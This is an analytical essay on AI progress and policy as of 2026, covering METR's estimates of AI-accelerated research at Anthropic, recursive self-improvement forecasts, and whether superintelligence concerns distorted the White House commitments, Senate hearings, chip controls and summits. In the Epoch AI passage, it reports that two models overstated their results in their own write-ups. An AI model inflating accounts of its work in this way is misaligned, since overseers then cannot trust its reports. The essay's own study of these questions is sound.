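Self-driving cars are now a poor example of an investment that has "yet to pay off". Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars still handle some unfamiliar events badly. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Even a perfect record would not be strong evidence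 for general intelligence, because the cars are specialised systems.

His claim that scientists supply the ingenuity behind AI's discoveries no longer holds in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made headway on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

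Ten days later an internal Claude model at Anthropic found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Many results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any method for 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* greater than zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that the model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

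In this case no scientist had to recast the problem into a form that suited AI. But mathematicians had stated it precisely decades earlier, and anyone can check a proof step by step. Few problems in government or business are like this, so it is still reasonable to doubt that success in mathematics will lead to general intelligence.

### Whether superintelligence is "more than just science fiction"

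The most relevant new evidence concerns recursive self-improvement, which could bring superintelligence much sooner than earlier trends suggest. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

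This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

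Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the rate of AI progress may matter more than it seems to. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI capabilities depend on computing power and algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With the same computing power, improving algorithms two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.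 Employees informally report about twelve times. If better AI keeps making researchers faster, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends on a chain of assumptions similar to those O'Shaughnessy criticised. For example, if labour mattered less than computing power, each increase in AI labour would speed up progress less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a slower forecast by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of the year. Forecasts can also be too cautious. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

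The research group Epoch AI found much less impressive results when it tested whether AI could do the inventing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

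These findings are compatible, because AI can speed up a lab by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the new ideas. METR measured what people and AI achieved together, whereas Epoch tested AI largely on its own. Epoch's test is more relevant to superintelligence, but it covered only one problem.

Some computer scientists still hold a position close to O'Shaughnessy's. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that scaling language models alone will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will work out the missing steps themselves as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, but METR has now measured an early form of this process. Newport is right that nobody has demonstrated a route to superintelligence,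 but he does not say which innovations are missing.

Taken literally, O'Shaughnessy's condition now holds. AI has solved hard research problems with little or no human help and is probably speeding up its own development, so superintelligence is more than science fiction. But the condition is weak, and nobody has shown a system that surpasses people in virtually all domains. Faster progress on well-specified tasks could still stall before producing one.

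Rapid progress is not evidence of catastrophe either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the labs, and points to attacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which resulted from an OpenAI experiment in the summer of 2026 and did not require superintelligence.

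Anthropic's threshold is a real checkpoint. The company would cross it if it observed or expected progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. So a warning came before any catastrophe, as Richards and colleagues had predicted. But METR thought it might have come months earlier, and METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. This is the problem of recognition that Swoboda and colleagues described. Anthropic admits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".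 Independent measurement would have been an inexpensive way to start fixing this in 2023, and worthwhile even for a government that shared O'Shaughnessy's doubts about superintelligence.

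## Whether a focus on superintelligence distorts policy

Governments have since made many of the choices that worried O'Shaughnessy, so his three questions can now be checked against the record. His evidence for diversion came mainly from two events in 2023, the White House commitments and Sam Altman's Senate testimony. The documents from both events only partly support him.

### The White House commitments

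Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments on 21 July 2023. O'Shaughnessy says they apply only to models beyond the industry frontier, but he leaves out the start of the clause he quotes. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* applies that limit only "Where commitments mention particular models", and three of the eight commitments have no such limit. In those three, the companies promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and develop AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

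The other five cover only models in scope:

- testing by internal and outside experts, known as red-teaming
- security for unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training
- rewards for outsiders who report flaws
- watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images
- public reports on what a model can and cannot do

O'Shaughnessy therefore overstated the limit, but his practical complaint still holds. The three promises not subject to the limit are also the vaguest, since a company can prioritize research on bias without changing any product. The more definite promises excluded everything then on sale, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which the clause names.

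However, the clause does not separate superintelligence from present harms. It set the threshold at the next generation of models, which could be only slightly better than GPT-4. Red-teaming had to cover bias and discrimination as well as biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Watermarks address deepfakes and disinformation, two of the problems O'Shaughnessy wanted governments to work on.

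On 12 September, two days before his commentary appeared, a second group of companies signed a version with a wider scope. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers any model more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company has produced. If the industry's best model scored 80 on a test and a company's own best scored 50, a new model from that company scoring 60 would fall outside the July scope but inside the September one. The change brought in commercial models well behind the frontier, but models already on the market remained outside it.

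In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, for the research group GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted other gaps. The companies did not explain how test results would affect a decision to release a model, and they promised no watermarks for text. Ee and O'Brien also wondered whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. That question is a good test of whether a focus on future models diverts policy, because a promise about those models does the most damage if it replaces a law about present ones.

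A focus on superintelligence did not distort policy in the short run. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. The later threat to protections against present harms came from a wish to build AI faster, not from a fear of superintelligence. The Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation, according to Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*. It also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected.

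### Altman's testimony

O'Shaughnessy's other example is the hearing of 16 May 2023, transcribed in full in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator Mazie Hirono mentioned a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest and asked what kind of licensing scheme could protect the country from harmful content. Altman suggested requiring labels on AI-generated images. Hirono pointed out that this would not need a whole licensing scheme. Altman agreed and explained that he wanted licences for systems approaching AGI, "not for what these models are capable of today".

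The phrase O'Shaughnessy quotes comes from an exchange in which Altman had just proposed a rule for a present harm. Altman did reserve the stronger remedy for future systems, but he was not entirely consistent, since he had earlier said yes when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence.

O'Shaughnessy also writes that Altman brushed aside questions about privacy and copyright. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit not to train models on artists' copyrighted work without their consent. He did not commit, but said that OpenAI's music generator was a research release, that creators deserved control over their work and that the company was still discussing payment with them. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about paying local newspapers, he said he hoped OpenAI's tools would help them but offered no payment.

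"Brushed off" fits Altman's answers on copyright better than his answers on privacy, which were more specific. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a national privacy law would be good, and that people should be able to delete their data and keep it out of training. When Ossoff asked about personal information taken from the open web, Altman said he had meant only what users type into the system. He told the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, that OpenAI did not train on data that business customers submitted through its programming interface, and that it kept this data for 30 days to check for abuse.

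The hearing as a whole is weak evidence that the senators were preoccupied with superintelligence. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Near the end, Senator Josh Hawley listed the dangers he had noted: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman said they had spent most of the time on current risks, which he thought appropriate, and asked the senators to discuss more capable systems as well.

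### Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another

Two documents are not enough to settle a general claim about attention. Swoboda and colleagues, whose reconstruction of the distraction argument appeared earlier, examine each effect that critics attribute to talk of existential risk. They ask whether the effect exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

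They think ChatGPT explains the surge in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion in 2023, better than warnings of extinction do. They grant that executives dominate policy discussions, but note that this has been true in many industries and that tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. On legislation, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that critics have largely failed to support the distraction argument, but concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might fund work to remove bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this achieves little.

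Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which gives him an interest in this conclusion. The California example is also weaker than he and his co-authors suggest, because the veto was one governor's decision and came after legislators and their staff had already spent time on the bill.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite 2023 figures on public interest and funding. In a statistical model of Google searches, a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million in August 2023, more than twice its largest previous grant. But foundations take months to arrange grants, so this one could not have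 shown a slower change in priorities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports a much larger sum on the other side, more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute for work on existential risk from AI. That money counts as diverted only if the donor would otherwise have spent it on present harms, which nobody has shown.

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential threats, present harms or benefits, depending on the group. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ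 in content rather than tone.

As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows their effect on views of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
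| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred | 1–10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction argument held for individuals, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 just misses statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (adjusted *p* = 0.051). Study 3, with 4,800 participants, found no such fall, though it differed from Study 2 in having no British participants and asking each person to rate every statement instead of one. The only clear result in the table is the rise of 0.18 in Study 1, so if anything the warnings made people slightly more worried about present harms. In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

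O'Shaughnessy's claim was about governments, though, and their time is limited. A person can rate two dangers at nine out of ten, but a committee that spends a day on one bill can't spend that day on another. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than a year of lobbying. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also think the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Public concern still matters indirectly, because politicians have a reason to act on problems that continue to worry voters.

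*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a stronger version of the claim about institutions, arguing that attention and money go to rules that nobody can design until the threatening system exists. This is persuasive for detailed rules on controlling a superintelligence, but it does not apply to testing, incident reporting or outside audits, which governments can require of existing models.

American states offer a more direct test, since they passed much of the country's AI law after 2023. By 2024 they had enacted more than 131 AI-related laws, up from one in 2016. Migineishvili and colleagues studied all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, while eight (44%) discussed misinformation. Since the reports barely consider superintelligence, it can hardly have crowded out present harms. Yet the committees treated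 risks briefly and gave more weight to AI's benefits. Institutions can overlook present harms even when they aren't discussing extinction, and asking O'Shaughnessy's first question would not reveal this.

### Chip controls and licensing

O'Shaughnessy feared that belief in an imminent superintelligence would push chip policy towards extreme options. The original American controls on selling advanced chips to China date from October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the Commerce Department justified them by citing military uses, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a far broader rule that capped chip exports to most of the world. The official reasons were again weapons, cyber-attacks and surveillance.

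Beliefs about AGI did play a part, however. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that systems fitting the label would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. He defended the controls as a way for the United States to keep its lead. This is close to what O'Shaughnessy predicted, but commercial interests were strong enough to reverse the policy. The Trump administration withdrew the broad rule in May 2025, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, more powerful than those previously allowed, to approved customers in China.

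Licensing got less far. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed it in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. Their scheme covered advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses of AI, such as facial recognition, so it would have addressed some known problems even if superintelligence never arrived. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that in 2024 Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young asked for an analysis of how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, so that policy could be based on the results. An analysis is a modest response to uncertainty, and O'Shaughnessy could accept it.

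Altman shared O'Shaughnessy's worry about small companies and open-source projects, and at the hearing he proposed to exempt them. He told Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, but that he would prefer one based on capability, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus replied that regulation might still keep "the little players" out.

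A computing threshold is simple to apply but goes out of date. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to Kaplan, some of Anthropic's 2026 frontier models fall below that line, so a rule meant to spare small developers would now miss some of the most advanced models. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but someone has to test a model to know whether the rule covers it.

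*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes SB 1047 as aimed largely at hypothesised existential risks. The bill required safety plans rather than licences. The harms it listed included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons and cyber-attacks causing at least $500 million in damage, neither of which requires superintelligence. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King gave similar grounds for their own 2024 framework, which covered AI that helps people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

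Swoboda and colleagues cite some evidence for this danger, a 2022 experiment in which researchers made an AI system built to design medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The experiment supports rules on misuse, but not necessarily rules based on model size, because the system was a specialised tool that a law aimed at the largest general-purpose models would not have covered. Newsom made a similar objection in his veto, and also objected to the burden on California's companies. Altman's exemption has the same weakness, which he partly acknowledged when he told Welch that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

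The worst harms O'Shaughnessy feared have therefore mostly not occurred. Legislators and governors considered them and held back, and the one sweeping measure officials adopted lasted about four months. His second question was sensible, but it covers too many rules if officials treat every rule for powerful models as a rule about superintelligence.

### Who takes part

O'Shaughnessy's concern about exclusion found support within weeks, when more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, among the signatories. They called the summit "a closed door event" that concentrated on speculation about remote existential risks, and said people were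 already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited".

The letter's organisers objected to the summit's guest list and agenda, which they saw as connected. In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Abby Burke, the group's policy manager, complained that the government had shut out people harmed by AI while letting the businesses that profit from it set the agenda. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The government defended this by saying that existing international and domestic processes were better places to handle bias and job losses.

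*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains that if "safety" means only preventing future catastrophes, experts on present harms have nothing to contribute to discussions of it, so they can be left out without anyone deliberately excluding them. This definition also lets companies talk about safety while resisting rules on their current products.

Only ten countries and the European Union, mostly members of the G7, issued the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which fits the pattern O'Shaughnessy described. Later efforts involved more countries. France and India chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, where about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February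 2026. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly also created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance open to every member state, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026.

The summits became broader as "safety" disappeared from their titles, which fits O'Shaughnessy's explanation but does not prove it, because France and India had their own reasons to invite more countries. A larger meeting also does not necessarily give those who attend more influence. The Paris statement was not binding, and two of the countries with the most important AI companies and research did not sign it.

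Domestic hearings suggest another cause of exclusion. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Workers and campaigners could submit letters, and the printed record of the first hearing includes one from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, but only Altman, an IBM executive and Marcus testified at it. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, both present harms. Changing the subject from superintelligence to known problems would not by itself have changed who testified.
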